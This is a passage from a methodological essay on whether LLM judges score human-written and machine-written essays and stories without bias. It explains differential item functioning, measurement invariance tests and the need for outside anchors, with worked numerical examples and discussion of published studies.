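This check may make both methods look better than they are. Randomly chosen people differ from one another, but 20 runs of one chatbot will often repeat the same mistakes. The effective sample size for the chatbots is probably closer to six than to 120, so significance tests on real chatbot data will overstate significance, and this check can't detect that.

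The two methods also give opposite directions for all 20 items that both flagged. For instance, the Mantel-Haenszel table lists item 16 as harder for chatbots. Matching couldn't plausibly reverse such a large gap when the groups' totals were so similar, so the table's labels are probably swapped.

Neither method flagged item 20, although chatbots answered it correctly in every run and only 55% of students did. This may be because the odds of a correct answer are infinite for a group that makes no mistakes, which makes both calculations fail. The same problem occurs when a judge gives full marks to every text from one source.

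Two chemistry experts looked for patterns in the items that logistic regression flagged. They concluded that the chatbots did well on questions that required applying formal rules, and badly on those with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The experts knew which group each item favoured and did not compare the flagged items with the unflagged ones, so these explanations are only hypotheses.

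In this study, the chatbots are examinees, and an answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. DIF therefore shows that people and chatbots are good at different things, unless it comes from statistical artefacts or from answers the chatbots may have seen in training. A judge's score for an essay's organisation depends on both the essay and the judge, so DIF could come from either.

### A biased criterion or a different set of strengths

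Suppose a fair judge gives two essays these scores:

| | Grammar | Organisation | Evidence | Originality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essay | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Machine essay | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

If machine essays are generally fluent but shallow, a DIF analysis will show them scoring higher on grammar and organisation, and lower on evidence and originality, than human essays with the same total score. These differences appear because essays with the same total can still differ in fluency and depth. They aren't unfair, because each score correctly describes the essay.

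A better match would account for the rubric's structure. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* reports simulations in which matching on scores that reflected the test's several dimensions worked well, but matching on the total score did not. For an essay rubric, this would mean matching on separate scores for language and content, which would be very noisy with only two or three criteria in each.

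Testing programmes also treat DIF as a reason for review, not as proof of bias. NAEP sends its class C items to a committee of test developers and subject specialists, who decide whether the difference is unfairly related to group membership. For a rubric, the decision depends on what the criterion is meant to measure. In the GRE study, machine essays had fewer errors in usage and mechanics than human essays, so they deserved somewhat higher marks for correct language. It would be unfair if the judge also gave them higher marks than human essays with the same number of errors. One can check for this by matching essays on error counts instead of total scores, but no similar count exists for originality.

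Another approach is to change the text. *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* (Schmitt, Holland and Dorans, 1992) distinguishes observational studies of existing items from randomised studies of items built to test an explanation. In *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (2025), Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues applied a similar idea to essays. They asked GPT-4o to score the content of 5,875 student essays while ignoring language errors, then inserted spelling mistakes or Spanish words and had it score the essays again. The ideas stayed the same, so any systematic change in score had to come from the language.

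The changes lowered the average score for all but the weakest quarter of essays, and spelling mistakes had the largest effect. In the weakest quarter, adding Spanish words raised the average, but rescoring the unaltered essays raised it even more, because some had scored low by chance the first time. Without the rescoring, the Spanish words would have seemed to help. Individual scores also changed a lot. After the researchers replaced 40% of the eligible words with Spanish cognates, such as "océano" for "ocean", one essay's score fell from 0.45 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1, and another's rose from 0.15 to 0.60.

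The same design could test whether a judge overrates fluent machine prose. Researchers could roughen the language of machine essays, or polish human ones, and see whether the scores for evidence change. Unlike DIF analysis, this doesn't need a matching score, because each essay is compared with its own edited version. But someone has to check that the edits didn't change the argument, and the method tests only the features the researchers choose to edit.

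### Eleven dimensions of creativity

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, come close to providing the data for a DIF analysis of human and machine text. They collected 100 short stories written by people on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. The judge scored each dimension in a separate call to limit halo effects.

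The people's average scores differed significantly between the sources on only two dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories. The judge gave the machine stories significantly higher scores on all 11. The gaps below are the machine average minus the human average:

| Dimension | Gap in people's scores | Gap in judge's scores | Judge's average for human stories |
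|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 | 4.42 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 | 4.61 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 | 4.86 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 | 4.43 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 | 4.34 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 | 4.20 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 | 4.68 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 | 4.77 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 | 3.53 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 | 4.65 |
| Overall creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

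Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge strongly favours machine stories. On nine of the 11 dimensions, the gap between machine and human stories is wider in the judge's scores than in the human raters', by up to 0.55 points for novelty. But counting significant results exaggerates how much the judge and the raters differ. For overall creativity, the two gaps are almost the same, yet only the judge's is significant (p = .004, versus p = .569 for the raters). The judge's scores barely varied, so even a small gap could be significant, whereas the raters' scores were noisy, with only about two ratings per story.

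The ceiling also distorts the judge's gaps between machine and human stories. The judge gave every machine story a 5, the highest score, for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity. Its scores for human stories averaged 4.86 for elaboration, so its gap on that dimension could not exceed 0.14, while the gap in people's ratings was 0.37. The judge seems to favour machine stories less than people do on elaboration only because it could not score them any higher.

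For these six dimensions, nobody can estimate the size of the DIF in the judge's scores. If a pass means a score of 5, no machine story fails, so the numerator of the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is zero and delta is infinite. Logistic regression has much the same problem. Treating the scores as ordinary numbers would produce an estimate, but the ceiling would limit its size.

The judge's total would also be a poor matching score. Most of the variation in the machine stories' totals comes from usefulness, which the rubric defines partly as whether a story is a valid response to its prompt. The judge's instructions included the story but not the prompt, so it couldn't check this. On the human stories, the judge's surprise scores had essentially no relationship with people's scores (rank correlation .01). The highest correlation, for elaboration, was only .31.

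The people's scores allow a fuller DIF analysis. Across the 11 dimensions, people scored machine stories an average of 0.14 points higher than human stories. The gap was 0.23 points above that average on elaboration and 0.27 below it on surprise, as one might expect if machine stories were very detailed but predictable. However, each gap has a standard error of about 0.13, so the result for surprise could be chance.

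The comparison has other weaknesses. People and models wrote from different prompts, so one set may have had better premises. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, and all the stories were available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, and the language models had translated their own. Some raters may have read machine prose in both sets, which could have hidden a real difference in style. A better test would give people and models the same prompts, have everyone score the original English, and use a judge whose scores don't cluster at 5.

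## Measurement invariance: whether the whole rubric measures the same thing in both sources

DIF analysis checks one criterion at a time and relies on the rest of the rubric to measure quality. Measurement invariance analysis models all the criteria together and tests that reliance. To test Meredith's condition, that texts of equal quality have the same chance of each score whoever wrote them, researchers usually fit a factor model, which describes each criterion's score as a straight line plus error:

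score = intercept + loading × quality + error

The loading is the number of points a score rises when quality rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score of a text whose quality is zero, and the error is everything else that affects the score. A multi-group factor model has separate intercepts, loadings and error variances for each source, and the analyst tests how many of these can be held equal across the two sources.

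### Four levels of invariance

Each level adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What must match across sources | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria belong together | Organisation and evidence rise and fall together in human essays but are unrelated in machine essays |
| Metric | Loadings | Clarity tracks quality in human essays but is high in nearly all machine essays |
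| Scalar | Intercepts | The judge adds half a point for grammar to every machine essay |
| Strict | Error variances | The judge scores originality less consistently in machine essays |

As an example of the metric failure, suppose human essays have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the clarity score is 3.4 + 0.6 × quality for human essays and 4.4 + 0.1 × quality for machine essays. A machine essay of average quality gets one point more for clarity than an equally good human essay. At a quality of 2, both get 4.6, and above that the human essay scores higher. Because the gap changes with quality, no single correction could make the clarity scores comparable. Among machine essays, a high clarity score is also almost no evidence of high quality.

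Halo can make a judge's scores pass the configural level, because a single factor will fit both sources well. That factor may be the judge's general impression rather than the essay's quality.

### Why comparing averages needs equal intercepts

Errors average out to zero, so a source's average score on a criterion is its intercept plus the loading times its average quality. If the loadings are equal, subtracting the human average from the machine average gives

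gap in scores = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in quality

In the essay example, people averaged 3.4 and a machine averaged 4.2. With a loading of 0.6, that 0.8-point gap could come from an intercept gap of 0.5 points and a quality gap of 0.5 standard deviations (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8). Assuming equal intercepts would put the quality gap at 0.8/0.6, or 1.33 standard deviations. Metric invariance can't rule out an intercept gap, because it only requires equal loadings, which this example already has.

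*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that comparing observed averages on ordinal items, such as whole-number rubric scores, requires strict invariance, not just the scalar invariance that is enough by this algebra. Suppose a judge passes an essay on evidence whenever the judge's impression of it exceeds a cut-off, and the essay's true quality is one unit above that cut-off. The essay passes 84% of the time if the judge's impressions have a random error of one unit, and 98% of the time if the error is half a unit. A judge that read machine essays more consistently would therefore pass good ones more often than equally good human essays, even with equal loadings and cut-offs.

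### Running the test

The analyst starts with a model that imposes only the same structure on both sources, then makes the loadings equal across sources, then the intercepts, then the error variances. Each step worsens the fit slightly, and the analyst checks whether it worsens too much. Because a chi-square test in a large sample will reject a model over even trivial differences, most researchers look at changes in two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which all the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and 0 is a perfect fit. Under cut-offs that Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007, a level of invariance holds if CFI falls by no more than .010 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015.

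*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to people and a language model. It compared 331 real people's answers to a 25-item questionnaire about computing skills with answers from GPT-4o mini, which was told to impersonate 331 British people of given ages and genders.

| Level | CFI | Change | RMSEA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
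| Configural | .953 | | .084 | |
| Metric | .937 | −.016 | .096 | +.012 |
| Scalar | .906 | −.031 | .115 | +.019 |
| Strict | .819 | −.087 | .156 | +.041 |

Scalar and strict invariance clearly fail. Metric invariance fails on CFI but passes on RMSEA, which Cipriani and colleagues count as partial support, although the rule they had set required passing both. The configural model's RMSEA of .084 also exceeded their limit of .080 for an acceptable fit, so even configural invariance is doubtful.

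The fit indices also don't measure bias in rubric points. A fall of .012 in CFI could come from one badly biased criterion or from small differences in all of them, and it doesn't show how much of the gap between the sources is due to bias. An analyst should therefore report how much the estimated quality gap changes when the intercepts are allowed to differ. This check also can't detect a bonus that raises every criterion in proportion to its loading.

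### How many criteria and texts

A one-factor model estimates a loading and an error variance for each criterion. With three criteria, it has six parameters to reproduce six variances and correlations, so it always fits perfectly and the configural level can't fail. Four criteria leave two degrees of freedom per source, five leave five, and 11 leave 44. A rubric with five criteria can be tested, but only weakly, and it has too few criteria to support separate factors for language and content. D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues argue in *Scale length does matter* that the number of items also affects how well invariance tests work.

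Cipriani and colleagues cite rules of thumb for developing questionnaires, which call for ten respondents per item or about 300 in all. With texts in place of respondents, 300 from each source would be a reasonable minimum. But essays from one model provide less information than the same number from different models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, faced the same problem with questionnaires that 25 models each answered 30 times, and weighted the answers so that each model counted once. By that standard, a claim about machine text in general needs essays from many models, and a claim about one model needs its essays on many prompts.

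### When machine text hardly varies

A factor model estimates loadings from differences between texts, so it can't estimate a loading for a criterion on which every machine essay gets a 5. Sühr and colleagues had this problem when they gave GPT-4 the same 60-item personality test 100 times for their position paper. They had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them never changed.

Low variance in quality can also make a sound criterion look faulty. Suppose a criterion has a loading of 0.6 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 in both sources, but quality has a standard deviation of 1 among human essays and only 0.4 among machine essays. Quality explains 59% of the variance in the human scores and 19% in the machine scores. The standardised loadings, which are the correlations between quality and the criterion score, are .77 and .43. They differ even though the criterion works identically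 in both sources, so tests of metric invariance should compare the unstandardised loadings.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which has a loading of .60 on open-mindedness in people and .25 in GPT-4. The trait therefore explains about 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. This example is weaker because both loadings are standardised and GPT-4's comes from repeating one prompt, so much of the difference could reflect how little variation there was for the trait to explain.

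Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, give an example of one group avoiding part of a scale. They had a language model answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 invented Koreans, and compared the answers with those of 6,245 real adults. On the two halves of the questionnaire, the spread of the simulated skill levels was 0.62 and 0.73 times the human spread. The language model chose the lowest of four answers at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% and 21.5% for people. For one half, the software couldn't fit a four-category statistical model to the simulated answers. The usual remedy is to merge the two lowest categories, but this would have given 25.8% of the real respondents the lowest possible score on that half. Similarly, if machine essays never score below 3 on a rubric, merging the lower scores would let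 the statistical model fit, but the rubric could no longer distinguish bad human essays from mediocre ones.

The simulated answers still had an internal consistency of about .94, so high reliability is no sign that any of this is in order.

### Partial invariance and alignment

Full scalar invariance rarely holds, so analysts usually settle for partial invariance. They let the intercepts differ between sources for the criteria that violate invariance, and compare quality using the rest. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén's alignment method automates this. It fits the model to each source separately, then sets the average and spread of quality in each so that most criteria differ very little between the sources and a few differ a lot.

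Both methods involve a choice that the scores can't justify. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, all with loadings of 1, and the machine essays' average is 1.3 points higher on grammar and 0.5 points higher on organisation, evidence and originality. Each row below reproduces these gaps exactly:

| Quality gap | Intercept gap for grammar | Intercept gap for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
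| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.8 |

Partial invariance and alignment lead to the first row because it requires bias in only one criterion. That is sensible if bias is rare, but a judge might well underrate machine text on every criterion that requires careful reading, as in the third row.

Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019) simulated the relaxed methods because applied researchers did not know when these methods allow valid comparisons. Simulations can show which method works for a given pattern of bias, but someone with real scores doesn't know which pattern those scores have.

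### Is invariance necessary?

The standard view in psychology is that group averages can't be compared without scalar invariance. Sühr and colleagues apply this view to language models, calling invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The main argument for it is the algebra above, in which unequal intercepts can produce a gap in scores even when quality is the same.

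Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argue that invariance isn't necessary for comparing groups. In their analysis, scalar invariance means that the gap between groups is the same on every item once the items share a scale. But the average gap is still meaningful when the gaps differ, just as a drug's average effect is well defined even if it helps some patients more than others. In the example above, they would accept the second row, where the quality gap of 0.7 is the average over the four criteria. If the rubric's designers wanted grammar to count for a quarter of quality, a method that sets grammar aside measures something narrower than they intended. With several groups, partial invariance can also end up comparing each pair on different items. The gap between people and GPT might then be calculated from organisation and evidence, and the gap between people and Claude from grammar and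 originality.

This argument is stronger for questionnaires with a fixed purpose than for judged text. It depends on the extra 0.8 points for grammar reflecting better grammar in the machine essays. In that case, the average of 0.7 correctly describes how much better they are by this rubric. But if the judge just likes their phrasing, 0.2 points of that average are error, however quality is defined. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that researchers should remove an item when evidence from outside the model shows that the difference has nothing to do with the construct. For text, getting that evidence means checking the essays themselves.

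Other critics say the tests raise false alarms. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) studied international surveys of values and traced much of the apparent non-invariance to the limits at the top and bottom of the scales. Near either end, answers have less room to vary, so items correlate less and loadings shrink. In the Rasch model, the same improvement in quality can raise the pass rate three times as much in the middle of the scale as near the top. If human essays mostly lie in the middle and machine essays near the top, a linear factor model will give a loading about three times as large for human essays, even though equally good essays from either source have the same chance of passing.

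Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues point out in their reply, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, that factor models for ordinal items already let the relation between quality and scores flatten near the ends of the scale. These models are therefore the better choice for rubric scores, but like ordinal rater models, they can't help when nearly every machine essay gets top marks.

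The two sides also disagree about what a survey scale is. Welzel and colleagues treat a value as an index made up of survey items, as a price index is made up of prices, so the items needn't correlate the same way everywhere. Meuleman and colleagues treat the value as a cause of the answers and find too little theoretical support for the index view. An essay rubric could fit either view. If "quality" means whatever the criteria add up to, a factor model is the wrong test, although each criterion must still be scored fairly.

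Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answered with a mathematical proof of the artefact and repeated that non-invariant scales still predict other variables well. David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner have also objected to requiring invariance for every cross-cultural comparison, and *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) calls the tests rarely appropriate for comparative psychology. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* offers the most concrete evidence. In data on trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, simple averages and factor scores that allowed for small differences between countries were practically indistinguishable at the country level. This suggests that item biases often do little harm, but both measures come from the same answers, so a bias in all of a country's answers would affect them equally.

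### Equal measurement and equal prediction

The appeal to prediction conflicts with a result by the psychometrician Roger Millsap. He showed that a test that measures equally well in two groups will generally not predict equally well in both, unless the groups have the same distribution of the trait or the test has no random error.

Suppose a judge is fair, its scores have a reliability of .7 within each source, and machine essays really are 1 point better on average. An editor uses the scores to predict ratings by readers, who are also fair. Among essays with the same judge score, the machine essays are better by (1 − .7) × 1 = 0.3 points on average, for the same reason that an unreliable matching score creates false DIF. Readers will rate them that much higher, so the judge will seem to have underrated machine text.

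If a judge gave every machine essay an undeserved 0.43 points, this bias would exactly offset the effect of the judge's unreliability (.7 × 0.43 = 0.3), and its scores would predict readers' ratings equally well for both sources. Good prediction in every group therefore can't show that the scoring is fair. However, an editor who only wants to forecast readers' ratings may get better forecasts from the biased judge.

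### Tests that compared people with models

Almost all invariance research on language models has treated them as respondents to questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a test of the Big Five personality traits, collecting 100 completed questionnaires in each setting. They varied the answers by assigning the models personas, such as someone who loves to hike, or by fixing the first answer. In people, the items form five distinct groups, one for each trait. None of the models produced these groups in any setting, which is a configural failure. Low variance is a less plausible explanation for this failure than for the single loading in their later paper. However, the study covers only models from 2023.

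In another of the four studies by Cipriani and colleagues, GPT-4o mini answered a 15-item scale about noticing climate change in daily life. Its average scores didn't differ significantly from real people's on any of the four subscales, yet the invariance test failed at the configural level. In the last two studies, the researchers built new scales from simulated answers and then gave them to real people, and scalar invariance held. They had chosen items whose simulated answers fell into clean factors, which may explain why the new scales did better than the old ones.

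Contreras gave models a questionnaire written for them rather than for people, covering habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five factors with reliabilities of .93 or above, but on average they correlated at only .09 with human ratings of how the models behaved. The study had no human comparison group, so it didn't test invariance, but it shows that a questionnaire can consistently measure something that has little to do with its label.

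None of these results carries over directly to rubric scores, which also depend on an evaluator.

### No test of a quality rubric

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a quality rubric is measurement invariant across human and machine text. The study closest in method, *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), treated 32,000 human and machine texts as test items and 14 AI-text detectors as the examinees. The texts' difficulty and their power to separate good detectors from bad ones differed by source, though with much overlap. These results concern how hard the texts are to classify and have no bearing on how well they are written.

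*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) is closer in subject. Three students of Korean language and literature scored six school pupils' essays and 24 essays by four language models on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the pupils' 53.44. The raters gave the models' essays the maximum for spelling and related conventions in all 72 ratings, so scores on that criterion didn't vary in machine text and its loading there can't be estimated.

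The gaps on separate criteria also look like a scalar failure. If a rubric measures one quality and the intercepts are equal, the gap on each criterion is its loading times the same difference in quality, so every criterion should favour the same source. The models were ahead on 12 criteria, but the pupils were ahead by 3.06 points on creative content and by 1.18 on natural Korean phrasing. Either the rubric measures more than one kind of quality, or the raters applied some criteria differently to the two sources. The second explanation is plausible, because the raters had helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each essay as they scored it. They also agreed poorly about creativity and phrasing. The data aren't sufficient to tell which explanation is right, because a one-factor model of this rubric would need 48 intercepts,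 loadings and error variances for the pupils' essays alone, and there were six essays.

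## Why outside anchors are needed, and which are available

More essays would help with a study as small as Park and Han's, but they would not solve the problem that came up with the Rasch model: if every criterion and every evaluator favours machine text by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if machine text were better by that amount. The full argument has four premises:

1. A text's score on a criterion is an intercept, plus a loading times the text's quality, plus random error.
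2. Any evaluator may have a different intercept for machine text on any criterion.
3. Machine text may differ from human text in average quality, and nobody observes quality directly.
4. The scores are the only evidence.

Take any account that fits the scores and change it in two places. Add c to the quality of every machine text, and subtract loading × c from the machine intercept on every criterion. The expected score of a machine text is then

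(intercept − loading × c) + loading × (quality + c) = intercept + loading × quality

The c has cancelled, so the new account fits as well as the old one, whatever the value of c. In this invented example, the judge is biased in account A and fair in account B:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text's real advantage in quality | 0 | 0.6 |
| Judge's bonus on a criterion with loading 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
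| Judge's bonus on a criterion with loading 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gaps in scores on the two criteria | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) give the same equivalence for pass/fail items in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*. They add that with three or more items and very large groups, this shift is the only thing the answers don't determine. The shift is a single number, so one criterion known to work the same way for both sources would be enough to determine it. If the loadings can also differ between sources, the answers don't determine the unit of the scale either, and the analyst needs a second fact to set it.

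To compare the sources, we have to give up one of the last three premises. Giving up the second means assuming that some criteria or evaluators are fair. Giving up the third means assuming that the sources are equally good, which presupposes the answer to the question being studied. Giving up the fourth means finding evidence that doesn't come from the scores, which an outside anchor provides.

### The limits of internal criteria

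Psychometricians have argued for half a century about whether test bias can be detected without an outside criterion. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* divides early research on test bias into studies that use an external criterion, such as success in college, and studies that use an internal one, comparing each item with the rest of the test. DIF analysis uses an internal criterion. Gregory Camilli's 1993 chapter, *The Case Against Item Bias Detection Techniques Based on Internal Criteria*, is one of several works that criticize this approach as circular. Shepard and colleagues compared methods for finding biased items on the Lorge-Thorndike intelligence tests and argued that internal methods are no substitute for checking scores against an external criterion.

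Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, doubt that differential item functioning (DIF) is a property of single items. In the Rasch model, the answers determine only how much harder one item is than another. An analyst can therefore find out whether the difference in difficulty between two items is the same in both groups, but not which item's difficulty has changed.

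Bechger and Maris show the consequences with six items answered by 2,768 trainee teachers in the Netherlands, who had entered from either vocational or secondary education. Standard methods flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. When items 14 and 16 were removed, the same methods cleared 22 and 24 and flagged item 3, which they had not flagged before. Bechger and Maris found that the items fell into three clusters: item 3 alone, items 14 and 16, and items 20, 22 and 24. Only the distances between items in the same cluster were the same for both kinds of trainee, and nothing in the answers shows which cluster is the fair one.

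For a rubric, an analyst can therefore establish that a judge's scores favour machine text by 0.5 logits more on organisation than on evidence, but not whether the judge overrates the machine text's organisation or underrates its evidence.

The same thing happens with whole tests. In *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* (2021), Humphry and Montuoro analysed a reasoning test taken by 1,604 Australian students. Boys were ahead by 0.255 logits on the nonverbal half, and girls were ahead by 0.095 on the verbal half. When each half is analysed separately, the gap appears simply as a difference in ability. Analysing the halves together shows that their estimates of the gap between boys and girls differ by 0.35 logits, but not which estimate is right. Humphry and Montuoro suggest giving students additional items as a frame of reference, which helps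 only if those items are fair.

Knowing how an item was made can sometimes justify using it as an anchor, without relying on students' answers. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took 13-item exams in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, nearly all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. But one item asked both groups to solve a system of three linear equations, with only the coefficients changed, so there was good reason to expect it to be equally hard for both.

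### Assuming that most criteria are fair

The usual solution is to assume that most items are free of DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in a review also called *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items whose true biases towards one group are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who mistakenly uses the fifth item as the anchor estimates the biases as −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and overestimates the group's ability by 0.8 logits. The three fair items then look biased against the group, yet the model fits exactly as well as it would with a fair anchor.

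To avoid this, one can choose the account with the smallest total absolute bias. In the Rasch model, this means subtracting the median bias from every item. The median here is 0, so the method gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues developed this into a procedure with valid p-values and confidence intervals, and worked out when it succeeds. In the Rasch case, it's enough that more than half the items are fair. Fewer can be enough if the biases run in both directions. With biases of −0.5, −0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the median is still 0, although only one item is fair.

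The method fails when most of the biases are in the same direction. Suppose a judge's bonuses for machine text on five criteria are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Their absolute values sum to 2.0, but subtracting 0.6 from each bonus lowers that sum to 1.4, so the method selects the wrong solution. In that solution, the two fair criteria appear to penalise machine text, and the quality of machine text is overstated by 0.6 logits. If all five bonuses are 0.6, the method detects no bias.

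The assumption that most items are fair may be less plausible for judged text than for exams. Chen and colleagues note that an exam programme looks for a few bad items to revise or discard, which is feasible only if most items are fair. That explains why programmes need the assumption but is not evidence that it's true. Programmes do at least have specialists who review questions for bias. A rubric has a handful of criteria, often scored by one judge whose general impression affects them all. If that judge likes machine prose, the scores on most criteria will probably be biased in its favour. Wallin and Huang list widespread bias in one direction as an unsolved problem for every method that works without known anchors.

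### A panel that shares one taste

Adding evaluators doesn't help if they have the same bias. Imagine fifty LLM judges from different companies, all trained on largely the same web text and similar human preference data. All fifty have learned to favor smooth, well-signposted prose, and each adds 0.6 points to every machine essay. They agree perfectly on every essay, and both the difference in differences between any two judges and the DIF on every criterion are zero. A panel of fifty fair judges would produce identical scores if the machine essays really were 0.6 points better.

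The example still holds if the judges don't agree perfectly. Suppose each judge's bonus is 0.6 points plus a personal part with a standard deviation of 0.3. A panel of nine judges would overstate the gap by about 0.6 points, with a misleadingly small standard error of 0.1 from the personal parts. Adding judges would shrink the standard error but not the 0.6-point overstatement.

Actual judges agree much less than this. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, found that four small open-weight models agreed poorly when scoring the same answers (Krippendorff's alpha of .235). But judges can disagree about individual answers and still all overrate the same source, and alpha doesn't separate that shared bias from the disagreement. A judge with different preferences would at least reveal that some judge is biased, though not which one.

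### Answers with checkable correctness

The most obvious anchor is a question with a known answer. One could collect correct answers from people and from models and have the judge score both. If the machine answers average 4.6 and the human answers 4.2, the 0.4-point difference can't come from correctness. Using that difference to correct essay scores requires assuming that the answers are equally good in every other respect the rubric counts, and that the judge favors machine text by the same amount in essays as in factual answers. The second assumption is doubtful. A judge that knows the answer can largely ignore style, but an essay on whether cities should ban cars has no answer key, so style may influence its score more.

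Such an anchor also requires a judge that can tell right from wrong. Guerra and colleagues checked this with 1,500 questions from three benchmarks. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored each question's correct answer and one wrong answer from 1 to 5, first without the correct answer in the prompt and then with it:

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
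| Average for correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average for wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers scored 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

Without the key, a wrong answer lost only 1.59 of a possible 4 points. A half-point bonus for fluent writing would offset almost a third of that loss.

The figures in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look. When the key was in the prompt, the judges rated how consistent an answer was with the reference, and the "correct" answer was the reference, word for word. The score of 4.90 therefore mostly shows that the judges could recognise identical texts. The 1.60 for wrong answers is more informative, but it too measures whether the judges could spot contradictions of a given text, not whether they knew the subject. The judges were also far weaker than the best current models, which would need the key less often.

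Guerra and colleagues used the scores given with the key to set the scale for their main experiment, in which the judges scored answers without it. Equating theory warns against this kind of link because the judging conditions differed, and the audit shows how much that difference mattered. The audit is still worth copying, because the usual computational checks, all of which their statistical model passed, would not have exposed a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

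### Texts damaged by a known amount

Most writing has no answer key, but a researcher can make it worse on purpose, for example by deleting the evidence from an essay, reversing one of its claims or shuffling its paragraphs. The original is then better than the damaged copy, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a judge that scores the two alike has missed the difference in quality.

Comparing a text with a damaged version of itself is of limited use for finding c. If the damage lowers quality by d, the score falls by loading × d, and the intercept cancels because both versions come from the same source. Suppose deleting the evidence takes a human essay from 4.0 to 3.4 and a machine essay from 4.5 to 3.9. Both lose 0.6 points, so the judge is equally sensitive to missing evidence in both. But the equal drops don't show whether the machine essay started half a point higher because it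 was better or because the judge adds an undeserved half point to machine essays.

Damaged texts are therefore useful as a test of loadings. If the machine essay had lost only 0.2 points when its evidence was removed, the judge might be giving credit for evidence because the prose is fluent. Damaged texts also make a gap easier to interpret, since half a point is nearly as much as an essay loses when all its evidence is removed.

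The assumption that the same edit harms both sources equally can easily fail. Deleting a paragraph may ruin a tightly argued essay but do no harm to a repetitive one. An essay near the top of the scale may also be good enough to still score 5 after the damage. It's safer to use several kinds of damage and have people check how serious each one is.

### Rewrites that keep the content

Rewriting a text in another style comes closer to measuring the bonus. Suppose human essays average 3.4. A person paraphrases them and the average stays at 3.4, then a language model rewrites the originals in its own style and the average rises to 3.8. If the content hasn't changed and the rubric gives no credit for style, the judge's preference for machine style adds 0.4 points. That would be half the gap in the example of essays averaging 3.4 and 4.2. The human paraphrase is a control, because rewriting alone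 might change the score. Researchers have run polishing experiments like this on scientific papers.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A model asked to change only the style may repair a muddled inference, add a missing step or cut a qualification that the argument needed. Another LLM used to check for such changes may bring in the same taste that the experiment is meant to measure. Most rubrics also give some credit for style. If "clear expression" is one of the criteria, some of the 0.4 points are deserved, and the experiment can't show how many. Using only the scores as evidence avoids this.

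Even a perfect rewrite of a human essay in machine style measures only the bias due to style. A judge might also favour the examples that models tend to choose or the positions they tend to take, which the rewrite doesn't change. Having people rewrite machine essays provides a useful check. If machine style adds 0.4 points to human essays but removing it from machine essays lowers their scores by only 0.1, then either the rewrites changed more than style or the judge's bonus for machine style depends on the essay.

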